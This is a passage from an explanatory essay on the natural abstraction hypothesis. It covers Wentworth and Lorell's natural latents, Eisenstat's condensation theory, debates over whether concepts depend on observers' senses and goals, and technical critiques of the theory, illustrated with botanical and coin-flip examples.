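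This is a good defence of discrete categories, but the point about boundaries still holds. Suppose two botanists find a cluster of short plants with a mean height of 2 metres and a cluster of tall ones, equally common and with the same spread. One estimates the tall cluster's mean at 8 metres and the other at 8.4. The boundary, where a plant is equally likely to belong to either cluster, is then 5 metres for the first botanist and 5.2 for the second, so they will classify a plant of 5.1 metres differently. The difference between their estimates could be arbitrarily small, so if a concept includes its exact parameters or boundary, there are concepts arbitrarily close to "tree". This doesn't refute Wentworth's claim if a concept is only the choice of a cluster, because the botanists then have the same concept and different estimates.

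Clustering gives a discrete set of possible concepts only if the data contain separate clusters. The colours in a photograph may shade into one another without forming 100 groups. Or suppose that measurements of a valley's plants fill a circular region of feature space evenly, and a botanist uses k-means to divide them into two clusters. Any straight line through the centre of the circle gives a stable division, whatever its angle, so her possible concepts form a continuum. Apples and oranges form separate clusters, but trees and shrubs may be closer to the evenly filled circle, since Castorena and colleagues found no gap between them in the proportions of their stems.

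People can also change the clusters, but only by changing the world. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes minivans and pickup trucks as two clusters of vehicles. Manufacturers could change these clusters by building enough vehicles of intermediate shapes, but nobody can change them just by viewing the same vehicles differently. Apple breeders did something similar when they bred fruit of intermediate sizes.

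### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states part of the hypothesis mathematically by defining a natural latent, a latent variable that captures exactly what several observations have in common. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations of a plant, such as its leaves and its bark, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable, such as its species. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

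The first is mediation. Once she knows $\Lambda$, seeing the leaves doesn't help her predict the bark any better:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is redundancy. She can work out $\Lambda$ from the leaves alone, and also from the bark alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Mediation requires the latent to include everything the observations share, and redundancy requires it to include nothing else. "Oak with 200,000 leaves" might mediate between leaves and bark, but it fails redundancy because nobody could work out the number of leaves from the bark. "Flowering plant" might be easy to recognise from either, but it fails mediation because someone who knew only that the plant flowers would still learn a good deal about the bark from the leaves.

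Real observations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. For redundancy, the error is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after someone sees only one observation, written $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ or $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$. The uncertainty between two possibilities is 1 bit if they are equally likely and about 0.47 bits if one has a probability of 90 per cent.

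Some sets of observations have no natural latent. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias three times. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip is far too little to reveal it. A single flip can reveal only its own result, which the other two flips don't determine. With 1,000 flips divided into two batches of 500, the bias becomes a fairly good natural latent, because either batch gives a reasonable estimate of it. Mathematically, the cases of 3 and 1,000 flips differ only in the size of the error.

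One can also easily construct natural latents that nobody would want as concepts. In one example, Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper, and Bob copies her green lines and adds random purple ones. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures. One reader concluded that completely arbitrary things can be natural latents. Another replied that the arbitrary choice was to study those two pictures. If a whole artistic movement copied the lines and business owners especially liked the results, the lines would be a useful clue to who lived in a house. A natural latent summarises what some observations share, but it may not be worth having a word for unless those observations matter.

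### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem is that if one variable mediates between two observations, it determines every variable that is redundant between them. To see why, suppose that every plant in a region is either an oak or a pine, and that its leaves alone or its bark alone would show which. Suppose also that Bob claims that the slope a plant grows on mediates between its leaves and its bark. On the north slope, 70 per cent of the plants are oaks and 30 per cent are pines. If slope mediated, leaves and bark would be independent there, so 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent, of the plants would have oak leaves and pine bark. No such plants exist, so slope doesn't mediate.

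The same argument works for any mediator. If a plant with a given mediator value has probability $p$ of being an oak, then a share $p(1-p)$ of plants with that value would have oak leaves and pine bark. This share must be zero, so $p$ is 0 or 1, and the mediator's value determines whether the plant is an oak.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If $\Lambda$ mediates with an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$, and $\Lambda'$ is redundant with an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

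$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The more frequent side is nearly redundant, because anyone who sees the second batch can usually tell which side came up more often in the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, so by the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more frequent side. Most of the 0.058 bits comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6 per cent of coins are in effect boundary cases. They are too close to fair for one batch to show which side came up more often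 in the other, and each leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty.

### When one person's concept must translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to a problem they trace to Quine. Two people can make exactly the same predictions while using completely different hidden variables to make them. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent he happens to use. The translation theorem has three assumptions:

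1. Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
2. They give the same probability to every combination of values of those parts.
3. Each of them has a latent that mediates between the parts.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is a natural latent. A natural latent is sufficient because it is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator, so his must determine hers. It is necessary because Bob could use the leaves themselves as his latent. They mediate between leaves and bark, since someone who already knows the leaves learns nothing more about them from the bark. For Alice's latent to be a function of his, she must then be able to recover it from the leaves. Bob could also use the bark, so she must be able to recover it from the bark too.

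The guarantee applies in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain information that Alice can't work out from hers. For example, his might include both a plant's species and its age, while hers includes only the species. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept even if they name it differently.

The assumptions limit what the theorem can show about real minds. It applies only if Alice and Bob agree about these two observations, though they may disagree about other things. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Abram Demski describes this as agreeing that certain variables exist, which is less than agreeing on everything about them. Minds with different senses might not agree even on that. The theorem also doesn't show that plants have any natural latents, or that Bob's brain contains a latent that mediates.

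The theorem therefore supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only conditionally. Wentworth and Lorell say that convergence between minds wasn't the main focus of their paper, but they suggest two plausible reasons to expect it, though neither proves that it happens. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a mind with limited memory that needs to predict one part of the world from another has a reason to store it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a mind that doesn't want to rely on any single observation has a reason to track it.

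### The cost of boundary cases, in bits

Boundary cases make a category less redundant, and the theorem shows how much this matters. Suppose a plant is equally likely to be of a tall or a short kind, and has two measurable traits, such as height and bark thickness. Within each kind, each trait is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is $-m$ for one kind and $+m$ for the other. Suppose also that the traits are independent given the kind. Kind then mediates exactly, so only redundancy can fail.

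If she measures one trait and finds the value $x$, the probability that the plant is tall is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2mx}}$$

Her remaining uncertainty is $H(p)$, the function used earlier to measure the noise in Dennett's patterns. The redundancy error is the average of $H(p)$ over all the plants. The mediation error is zero, so the theorem's bound is twice the redundancy error. The table also lists the share of plants with $p$ between 10 and 90 per cent, a rough measure of how common boundary cases are.

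| Distance between the means (standard deviations) | Plants that one trait leaves doubtful | Average uncertainty about kind after one trait | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 0.09 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 3 | 21% | 0.24 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 2 | 52% | 0.51 bits | 1.03 bits |

When the means are 4 standard deviations apart, the theorem is useful. A plant's kind carries 1 bit of information, and any latent that mediates between the traits leaves at most 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the kind. A plant exactly halfway between the means still leaves a full bit of uncertainty, but such boundary cases are too rare to affect the average much.

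When the means are 2 standard deviations apart, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its bound is slightly more than 1 bit, and 1 bit is the most uncertainty anyone can have about which of two kinds a plant belongs to. No proof from the same assumptions could lower the bound below 0.51 bits. If Bob's latent is the height of the plant, it meets every assumption and leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty about Alice's kind. Bob could then predict bark from height as well as Alice can without having anything like her concept.

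Measuring more traits can make up for overlap, as more flips did for the biased coin. Suppose the botanist measures eight traits, each with means only 2 standard deviations apart, and divides them into two bundles of four. If the traits are independent within each kind, each bundle works like a single trait with means $2\sqrt{4} = 4$ standard deviations apart, so the bound again falls to 0.17 bits. A category can therefore be a good natural latent even if its members overlap heavily with neighbouring categories on every single trait.

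This helps the case for "apple" more than the case for "tree". Apples differ from oranges in many traits that vary fairly independently among apples, such as skin colour and number of seeds. The traits that distinguish trees from shrubs are mostly measures of size, which are correlated even among trees, so combining several of them adds less information than the calculation assumes. The correlation also breaks the mediation condition.

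### Membership and parameters are different latents

In the worked example, the candidate natural latent was one plant's membership in a cluster, and the observations were that plant's traits. The parameters of the whole cluster are another candidate. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the two separately because the observations that should reveal a cluster's parameters are its other members.

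A single dog won't reveal the general properties of dogs, since it might have only three legs. The essay uses large random sets of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 dogs each as the observations. Any such set gives a decent estimate of how many legs dogs usually have, so the general properties are approximately redundant. If the sets are also independent once someone knows those properties, the properties are a natural latent. Closely related dogs could break this independence, but most dogs are not close relatives, so there are many suitable ways to choose the sets.

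The parameters can pass these tests even when membership fails them. Suppose two equally common clusters of plants have mean heights 2 standard deviations apart, the case where the bound on membership was empty. Two botanists each measure 10,000 plants, with none in common, and know everything about the clusters except the distance between their means. If one standard deviation is two metres, their estimates of the tall cluster's mean will typically differ by only about three centimetres, but they may still be unable to say which cluster thousands of their plants came from.

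The botanists' agreement about the tall cluster's mean again depends on the assumption that the clusters are bell curves. They also have to round the mean before they can measure its redundancy in bits, because it has infinitely many decimal places and no finite sample can determine them all. If the true mean is close to a rounding cutoff, their estimates may round to different values, so the rounded mean has boundary cases too.

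"Tree" has a further problem that mostly doesn't arise for "dog". One contributor argued that no single variable is a natural latent of all trees. If two trees come from a wood that contains only one species, and the first is a fir, the second will be a fir too, so the trees are not independent given only that both are trees. The contributor suggested treating "tree" as a second-order natural latent. "Fir", "acacia" and "elm" would each summarise many individual plants, and "tree" would summarise what those summaries have in common. This fits the biology quite well, since heredity makes each species a cluster, while the resemblance between species has another cause.

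### Knowing that a summary exists without knowing its value

The general properties of a species include its typical genome. A dog's genome takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, far more than anyone could memorise, and nobody can read it by looking at dogs. Yet people reason as though dogs share such a set of properties. Wentworth distinguishes knowing that a summary exists from knowing its value. For example, a gardener can believe that all the oaks in a wood share a genetic sequence, and that a sample of them would reveal it, without knowing any of the sequence.

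This explains how people can make discoveries about a concept they already have. When biologists first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they learned part of the information in a summary they were already using. They kept the concept "tree" rather than replacing it with a new one such as "cell-tree." Kripke and Putnam's theory of names also allows for such discoveries.

It is also a problem for one reason to expect minds to converge, which is that natural latents are the smallest summaries worth storing. People use one that is too large for them to store. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* acknowledges this and calls the usefulness of such latents an open research question.

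### Condensation

A single natural latent can't represent a whole system of concepts, such as "plant", "tree", "oak" and one particular oak. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows many latents, each about its own set of observations.

Demski explains the theory in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk looks up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text she fetches. If everything is in one notebook, she fetches all of it for even the simplest question, but if each answer has its own notebook, she may fetch the same information several times. The best arrangement puts shared information in a notebook of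 its own, tagged with exactly the questions that need it.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, either animals or tools. Three more fair coins then choose three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is one bit of information, and each word adds one more. The table shows how many bits a clerk must fetch under three arrangements.

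| Question | Each word stored whole | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | Least possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A perfect condensation has the least possible cost for every question, and in this example only the arrangement that tags the topic with all three words does. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observations agree on the information in each latent combined with all the broader latents above it, and that nearly perfect ones nearly agree. One botanist might record that oaks have bark under "oak" and another under "tree", but "oak" and the broader concepts above it would together contain the same information in both systems. Kirchner used the cost to compare ways of extracting concepts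 from small language models, but did not test whether good systems agree.

Results from 2026 connect natural latents with condensation. Given a natural latent, one can build a condensation by putting the latent at the top and leaving everything else with the individual observations, though the error may double. Conversely, one can take any group of observations in a good condensation and collect every latent that contributes to more than one of them. Together these latents mediate between the observations, and someone who has seen all but one of the observations can recover the latents. This is a weaker form of redundancy than Wentworth and Lorell require. The stronger form holds if no smaller set within the group shares information of its own, a condition that fails in a wood with several species. The result that two natural latents agree is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

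Demski points out that some observations have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation. The theory also doesn't account for how much computation the clerk has to do. Its results depend on the rule about fetching every notebook with a matching tag, which Demski finds artificial.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks when the concepts in two good systems match one to one. His definition of an almost perfect condensation requires, among other things, that someone can recover each latent from a large enough share of its observations. (*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a follow-up, shows that low fetching costs guarantee this, but that the converse needs a stronger assumption.) A one-to-one match also requires the latents to be well separated, so that they describe clearly different sets of observations. Otherwise, a concept in one system may correspond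 only to a small group of concepts in the other.

One of his examples is a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's approximate position and another for the details of a branch. The two latents stay separate if the branch is small, because someone can recover the tree's shape without looking at the branch. When the branch is a large part of the tree, nobody can recover the overall shape without it, so information about the branch and the tree becomes hard to separate. The gardeners' plant is an awkward case by this standard, since each of its three stems is a large part of the whole.

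Another example challenges Wentworth's claim that concepts are discrete. A walker steps left or right at random. One observer summarises the path by recording the walker's position after 8, 16 and 24 steps, and another records it after 7, 15 and 25. Each can fill in the steps between by adding more waypoints. Eisenstat expects each waypoint in one system to be roughly predictable from a few in the other, but not to match any of them exactly. Step 16 is no more special than step 15, and the two observers understand the path equally well. Their concepts are close but not identical, which Wentworth's claim rules out.

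Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to look for what different minds have in common without assuming that any one representation is the correct one. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

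### Can anyone recognise a dog from one atom?

Natural latents also depend on how someone divides an object into parts. One of Wentworth's readers objected that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. "Dog" is therefore not redundant across the atoms of a dog, even though it seems to summarize them well. The information is in how the atoms are arranged. In an extreme case, a message can be encoded in whether two coins match, so that seeing only one coin reveals nothing about the message.

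Larger parts make it easier to identify the whole. For example, a piece of tissue that contains DNA is enough to identify a dog. But the reader described a precisely built nanomachine where you couldn't tell from any small part what the whole was doing, and thought many concepts might be like that.

Wentworth agreed that requiring each part to reveal the concept is too strict for most everyday concepts. Requiring only that the concept survive the loss of any one part is too lenient, because people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. He would like a condition in between, perhaps that most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms are enough to identify the concept. The obvious version fails, because an elaborate code like the one with the two coins could meet it even if no smaller sample revealed anything. The parts of such a code would need an enormous number of possible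 states, so a limit on their complexity might rule it out, but he described the problem as still under study.

The objection affects "tree" more than "apple". The taste, cells or DNA of almost any piece of an apple's flesh would identify it as apple. A leaf's DNA would identify the plant's species, but someone who had never seen that species couldn't easily tell from the DNA whether it was a tree, because trees and herbs have such similar genes for growth. A short piece of stem might not help either, because its proportions would be much the same in a shrub. Height and a single trunk are properties of the whole plant. The reader suggested that concepts might form a hierarchy, with molecules summarising atoms and larger things summarising molecules, so that nobody would have to recognise a tree directly from its atoms. Then "tree" would summarise the arrangement of a plant's stems, branches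 and roots, but nobody has yet worked out the mathematics.

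## Do natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses and goals?

The translation theorem assumes that two people observe the same things. But a honeybee and a botanist in the same meadow observe different things and use what they observe differently. Wentworth's hypothesis, as quoted in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, concerns information that is relevant "far away", but which information is relevant may depend on what the distant observer can detect and is trying to do. If so, "tree" could be a natural concept for people but not for every mind.

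### Pressure and the position of one particle

Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, raised this worry with Wentworth in a conversation published in February 2024. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful summary of a gas only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

Wentworth disagreed. Suppose an observer wants to use measurements of a gas now to predict where one particle will be in a minute. The particle's position is part of the gas's later state, and pressure, temperature and volume contain almost everything that ordinary measurements now can reveal about that state. They are therefore still the right summary for her, even though they barely narrow down where in the container the particle will be. Wentworth allowed one exception. If the observer cares only about the tenth binary digit of the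 position, which is whether the particle is in an odd or an even slice when the container is cut into 1,024 equal slices, no measurement helps and she needs no summary.

Soto was not persuaded. Pressure sorts the possible arrangements of particles into groups, one for each reading. The position of one particle sorts the same arrangements into different groups. Each pressure group contains arrangements from every position group, so a pressure reading gives no clue to where the particle is. Soto concluded that pressure summarises some features of the gas and not others.

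Wentworth replied that an observer can't freely choose which features to track. Her instruments determine which arrangements she can tell apart, and she can only choose to discard more of that information. Greater precision would hardly help, because the gas is chaotic. Suppose each collision multiplies an error in a particle's position by a hundred. An instrument a million times more precise would let her follow the particle for only three more collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes this as a vast plateau, where an observer who knows the energy of the gas can't improve her predictions, however intelligent she is, until she can simulate every particle.

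Soto inferred that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because an observer with different senses would start from different measurements and might need a different summary of them. Natural abstractions might also depend on the observer's goals, if a summary counts as natural only relative to something it helps to predict. Wentworth agreed with this restatement.

For a gas, natural abstractions depend only mildly on the observer, because across a wide range of instruments, measuring in more detail adds little the observer can use. This doesn't seem to be true of plants. A botanist who measures a valley's plants in more detail keeps learning useful things, such as each plant's species, then its age, then whether it has a disease, so where she stops depends on what she wants to know.

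### Thermal cameras and games with late rules

Wentworth hopes to find human concepts inside AI systems, so Soto asked why this dependence on the observer didn't worry him. A system that came to care about some pattern of molecules might develop categories that nobody else could understand.

Wentworth answered by describing a game whose players learn only near the end what counts as winning. Until then, they do well to gather resources and information and to build general-purpose tools, which will be useful whatever the goal turns out to be. Similarly, an agent that will discover its immediate goals later has a reason to track many natural abstractions and to be able to learn new ones quickly. Wentworth thinks people ignore most natural abstractions at any given moment but could learn practically any of them if they needed to.

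Soto restated the argument in terms of instruments. People can't see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera and then reason about heat almost as if they saw it. Two observers who keep extending their senses this way may lose their initial peculiarities and end up with similar concepts. Soto found this plausible but wanted quantitative arguments for how similar the concepts would become.

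Using more instruments widens the human view of the world but doesn't make it neutral, because people also choose the instruments. Another critic of the hypothesis points out that engineers design satellites using human theories, set their resolution and aim them at places that people find interesting. A forest survey that can't detect crowns less than five metres wide will miss most shrubs, so the gap it finds between forest and open ground will partly reflect the survey's design.

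A reader of the conversation objected that a mind can find patterns in its own observations without understanding the categories someone else uses. The gas example is misleadingly simple because a gas has only one good set of summaries. A realistic environment may have an enormous number, at many levels of detail, and a mind with limited resources will learn the few that help it. To understand another mind's category, it may first have to learn many simpler ones. The reader also doubted that anyone but a religious Jew would naturally form the category "kosher animal". A zoologist could quickly learn the rule for land animals (they must chew the cud and have split hooves), but would have no reason to invent it. Being able to learn a category on request is a weaker form of convergence than using it unprompted, and the original hypothesis predicted that minds would use the same categories.

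### Useful for what?

A commenter thought that Soto had overstated the observer's role in shaping concepts. People who realise that maps differ from the territory sometimes conclude that any map is acceptable. The commenter borrowed Dennett's example of the "center point of America", defined as a point with half the population on either side. This is easy to define but makes a poor concept, whereas almost any mind that tried to model the world would arrive at the concept of pressure. The commenter suspected that good categories pick out the parts of the world that affect many other things.

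Soto agreed that the world shapes our concepts of it. But he found the commenter's suggestion circular, because judging how much a category affects or helps to predict requires first deciding which things to count. He thought that if every possible way of grouping the world's states is counted, no category predicts more of these groupings than any other.

A small example supports him. Suppose a gas has four equally likely arrangements, A, B, C and D. There are three ways to divide them into pairs: A and B against C and D, A and C against B and D, and A and D against B and C. Knowing which pair contains the actual arrangement in one division gives no information about which pair contains it in either of the others, so no division predicts more than the others. As in Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, the symmetry comes from counting every property equally.

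Considering how the gas changes over time doesn't remove the symmetry between pressure and a single particle's position. In classical mechanics, each arrangement of the particles evolves into exactly one later arrangement, and no two evolve into the same one. All the arrangements in which a certain particle is now in the left half of the container therefore evolve into a definite set of later arrangements, and the particle's position now perfectly predicts whether the gas will be in that set. But the set is so intricate that nobody could recognise it, whereas pressure now predicts pressure later, which anyone can check with a cheap gauge. Pressure therefore has an advantage because limited observers can detect what it predicts. This advantage depends on the observer's limits, but not on one person's tastes, since every observer is limited.

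Soto considered calling an abstraction natural if it is a good summary for most observers on average. Someone would then have to decide which observers to include and how much weight to give each, just as a botanist has to choose a population of trees before calculating their average height.

The whitebark pine grows in upright and mat-like forms. Zack Davis, a blogger who has written a series of essays on categories, imagined that many people dislike the mats and use the species' name as an insult for them, unaware that the upright trees belong to the same species. Davis argued that the species would still be a natural abstraction, because anyone who measured more than shape would need it to explain what the mats and the trees have in common. His opponent replied that most people can't observe things that closely, and that concepts should suit the people in the conversation. Both can be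 right, since a word may be useless to its speakers even if it names a real cluster that a botanist would find.

### Two players who want different pixels

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when minds share abstractions, they do so almost entirely because they are similar. To isolate the effect of goals, he imagines a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each set randomly to black or white at the start. The player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player receives a score and a new game begins.

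Player A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half of the grid and each white pixel in the bottom half. Player B scores a point for each white pixel in the outer rim and each black pixel in the four-by-four square inside it. Both must use short programs, so neither can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. Harwood expects A to develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B to develop "rim" and "middle". The players have the same world, senses and memory, and differ only in their goals.

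The rim contains 10 of the 18 pixels in the top half and 10 of the 18 in the bottom half. Knowing which half a pixel is in therefore doesn't help predict whether it is in the rim, so no translation could recover B's categories from A's.

But the game may have too little structure to test the hypothesis. The starting colours are random, so one pixel's colour carries no information about another's, and there are no clusters for a player to find. The game illustrates how goals can produce categories in a world without clusters, but it doesn't settle whether goals would override clusters that exist. Suppose instead that each game begins with the top half almost entirely one colour and the bottom half almost entirely the other, and that the players see one pixel at a time and have to hurry. B could then use "top half" to predict which pixels will need flipping, even though its score isn't defined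 in terms of the top half.

One commenter proposed putting both players on the same grid. Each would have to predict what the other was about to flip, so both would learn all four categories. Harwood had anticipated a similar proposal when he discussed honeybees, which dance to tell one another where to find nectar. People can learn what the dances mean, but only after years of study by researchers who wanted to understand bees. Harwood thinks it is misleading to say that two minds naturally converge if they share categories only when one sets out to learn the other's. The commenter replied that bees and people may share the more basic concept of distance, even though bees don't measure it in metres.

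Harwood gives similar examples of other differences between minds. A system with a colour camera may develop the category "blue", while an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera will not. Someone who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one. A program with unlimited memory can win the pixel game by storing 36 separate rules, without using any categories. Harwood warns that if defenders of the hypothesis respond by requiring similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, they come close to claiming only that identical minds will use identical abstractions.

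### What would count against the hypothesis?

Wentworth replied to each of Harwood's conditions. He accepted one, softened another and rejected the other two.

| Two minds differ in | Would different categories count against the hypothesis? |
|---|---|
| Environment | No. The environments must be mostly the same |
| Senses | Only if the minds are highly capable. The more their senses differ, the more capable they must be |
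| Physical constraints or the pressures that shaped them | Yes, if both minds have become capable at a wide range of tasks |
| Goals | Yes, on the same condition |

The condition about general capability excludes both pixel players, because they need to be good at only one small game. Wentworth expects narrower or weaker minds to use different subsets of the same abstractions. He still predicts that their categories will come from a discrete list and won't vary along a continuum.

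Another reader of the essay gave evidence that people with different senses can have the same concepts. Some deafblind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat, a method called Tadoma, and Helen Keller, who was also deafblind, learned to speak. The reader thought such people could use all the abstractions that others use, perhaps with a different inner representation. But they learn those concepts from people who already have them, so their success is better evidence that the concepts can be learned than that people would form them alone.

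Harwood then asked about an agent that cares only about the exact positions of certain atoms. Wentworth expects even this agent to use natural abstractions to achieve its goal. To keep the atoms of one leaf in place for a year, for example, it would do better to find out whether anyone plans to fell the tree than to simulate every atom in the wood. Simulation is possible in principle, but it could take exponentially more computation. Wentworth therefore thinks an agent can reason correctly in full detail with an extreme amount of computation, make mistakes by using categories that don't fit the world, or use natural abstractions, which are the only way to reason correctly with little computation.

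This claim is more precise than the original, but it is hard to test. If two systems have different categories, a defender can say that one of them isn't general enough, or that each is using its own subset of the common list. For a fair test, researchers would have to define "general" and set limits on memory and computation before looking at the categories. They could then train systems with different goals in one environment, and keep only those that pass a wide range of prediction tests within those limits. It would count against Wentworth if one successful system couldn't learn another's categories from a few examples, or if repeated training produced a smooth range of categories instead of a short list. Eisenstat's random walk, in which one observer's waypoints fall between another's, is a simple case where a smooth range seems likely.

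Other versions of the hypothesis might be easier to test. Harwood reports that Alex Altair, a researcher who discussed the argument with him, suggested that small changes in an agent's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, and that only very strange goals should change them a lot. Testing this would require measuring how similar two goals are and how similar two sets of abstractions are. Harwood also proposes separating the claim that the world has an objective set of abstractions from the claim that minds will use it. One might prove the second claim by showing that no agent can reliably achieve its goals without that set.

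### Which technical criticisms remain?

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the mathematics behind the hypothesis in March 2023, and Soares published a more informal review the same month. They criticised an earlier version of the theory, and Wentworth and Lorell have since answered some of their objections.

The clearest improvement is that the theorems now cover finite systems. The early ones described what information survives at an unlimited distance, or in a system with infinitely many variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that most useful concepts apply to finite systems and distances. A rotating gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it, but noise erases all trace of that speed before it can reach another galaxy. Soares complained that a theorem about infinitely many variables couldn't explain the concept "window", because there are only finitely many windows.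 Wentworth accepted the criticism and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The theorems that Wentworth and Lorell published in 2025 apply to as few as two observations, with errors measured in bits.

They also removed a complication from an earlier draft, which used latents that the observations might determine only probabilistically. Wentworth and Lorell have proved that whenever such a latent exists, there is also one that the observations fully determine.

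A newer weakness is that the theorems require Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorems don't always hold if the predictions are only nearly the same, although a version that represents hypotheses as computer programs does. In a constructed example, two surveys each contain 10,000 yes-or-no answers that look like coin flips. Alice is sure the surveys are unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he gives a 1 per cent chance that somebody copied one survey from the other. Their probabilities for any outcome differ by at most one percentage point. For Alice, the surveys share no information, so their natural latent is empty. Bob has a latent that records whether anyone copied the survey and, if so, all the answers. It contains about 100 bits on average, and after seeing one survey Bob has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. This latent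 is almost perfectly natural under Bob's probabilities, but Alice has no equivalent.

The objection closest to Soto's is about how to divide the world into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Either particle alone reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist can also describe the pair by the position of their midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that the structure of the universe makes some divisions better than others, because things mostly affect what is near them, and it would be strange to mix the states of distant regions into one variable. Jenner answered that physicists find descriptions based on a centre of mass perfectly reasonable. The 2025 theorems don't settle the matter, because they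 assume that Alice and Bob can agree on a division.

The theorems also don't establish how easy a translation would be. If Bob stores a strongly encrypted copy of Alice's concept, his version contains the same information, but she may be unable to read it in any practical amount of time. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that a complete theory would have to cover how minds represent abstractions as well as what information the abstractions contain. Wentworth agreed and said he was working on it. The 2025 paper claims that translation is possible "in principle" and leaves Alice and Bob to work out which words match which latents.

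Soares's other main objection was that one of the earlier theorems assumed what it should have explained. It assumed that a small summary of the data exists and derived the mathematical form that the data must then have, but the puzzle is why small summaries exist so often. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap. The later work fills part of it by giving conditions for identifying a natural latent, but these conditions don't explain why trees, windows or anything else would meet them.

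Soares also predicts that a definition loose enough to include windows will include a vast number of other abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will largely determine which of them it notices. Wentworth's remark about subsets allows for this in weak minds. The theorems describe how latents that Alice and Bob already have are related, so they can't show how far this is also true of strong minds.

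### Are whales fish?

People who know the same facts can also disagree about which categories to use. In "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends the ancient Hebrews for classing whales as fish. He imagines King Solomon with one ministry for *dag*, roughly the creatures of the sea, and another for *behemah*, land animals such as cattle. Whales belong with the first because whalers, like fishermen, need boats, so a ministry of mammals would have served Solomon badly. Alexander argues that a category can't be false in the way a factual belief can, but that some categories are still better than others, depending on what people need them for.

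Davis replied in "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" (2019) and later essays that people use categories to predict what they haven't observed. Someone who hears "fish" expects gills and cold blood, and a boundary that makes such guesses worse has a drawback, regardless of what the person who drew it prefers. In one of his examples, an employee's only promotion is a new title, "Vice President of Sorting". The title groups the employee with other people whose business cards say "vice president", but that category doesn't help predict the employee's work or pay.

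The two agree on more than this suggests. Davis accepts that dolphins cluster with fish on some axes, such as body shape and habitat, and with other mammals on others, and that the choice of axes depends on what people care about predicting. Sorting whole numbers into odd and even, for instance, is a poor method for someone who needs to know how large a number is, because it groups 2 with 12,342 instead of with 3. But Davis noticed that this example works only because size was already the relevant feature, and he asked Wentworth where features come from. Wentworth proposed looking for summaries of the raw observations that make the parts independent, then repeating the process on those summaries. The observer then no longer has to choose the axes, but the result still depends on the observer's senses, as Soto had found.

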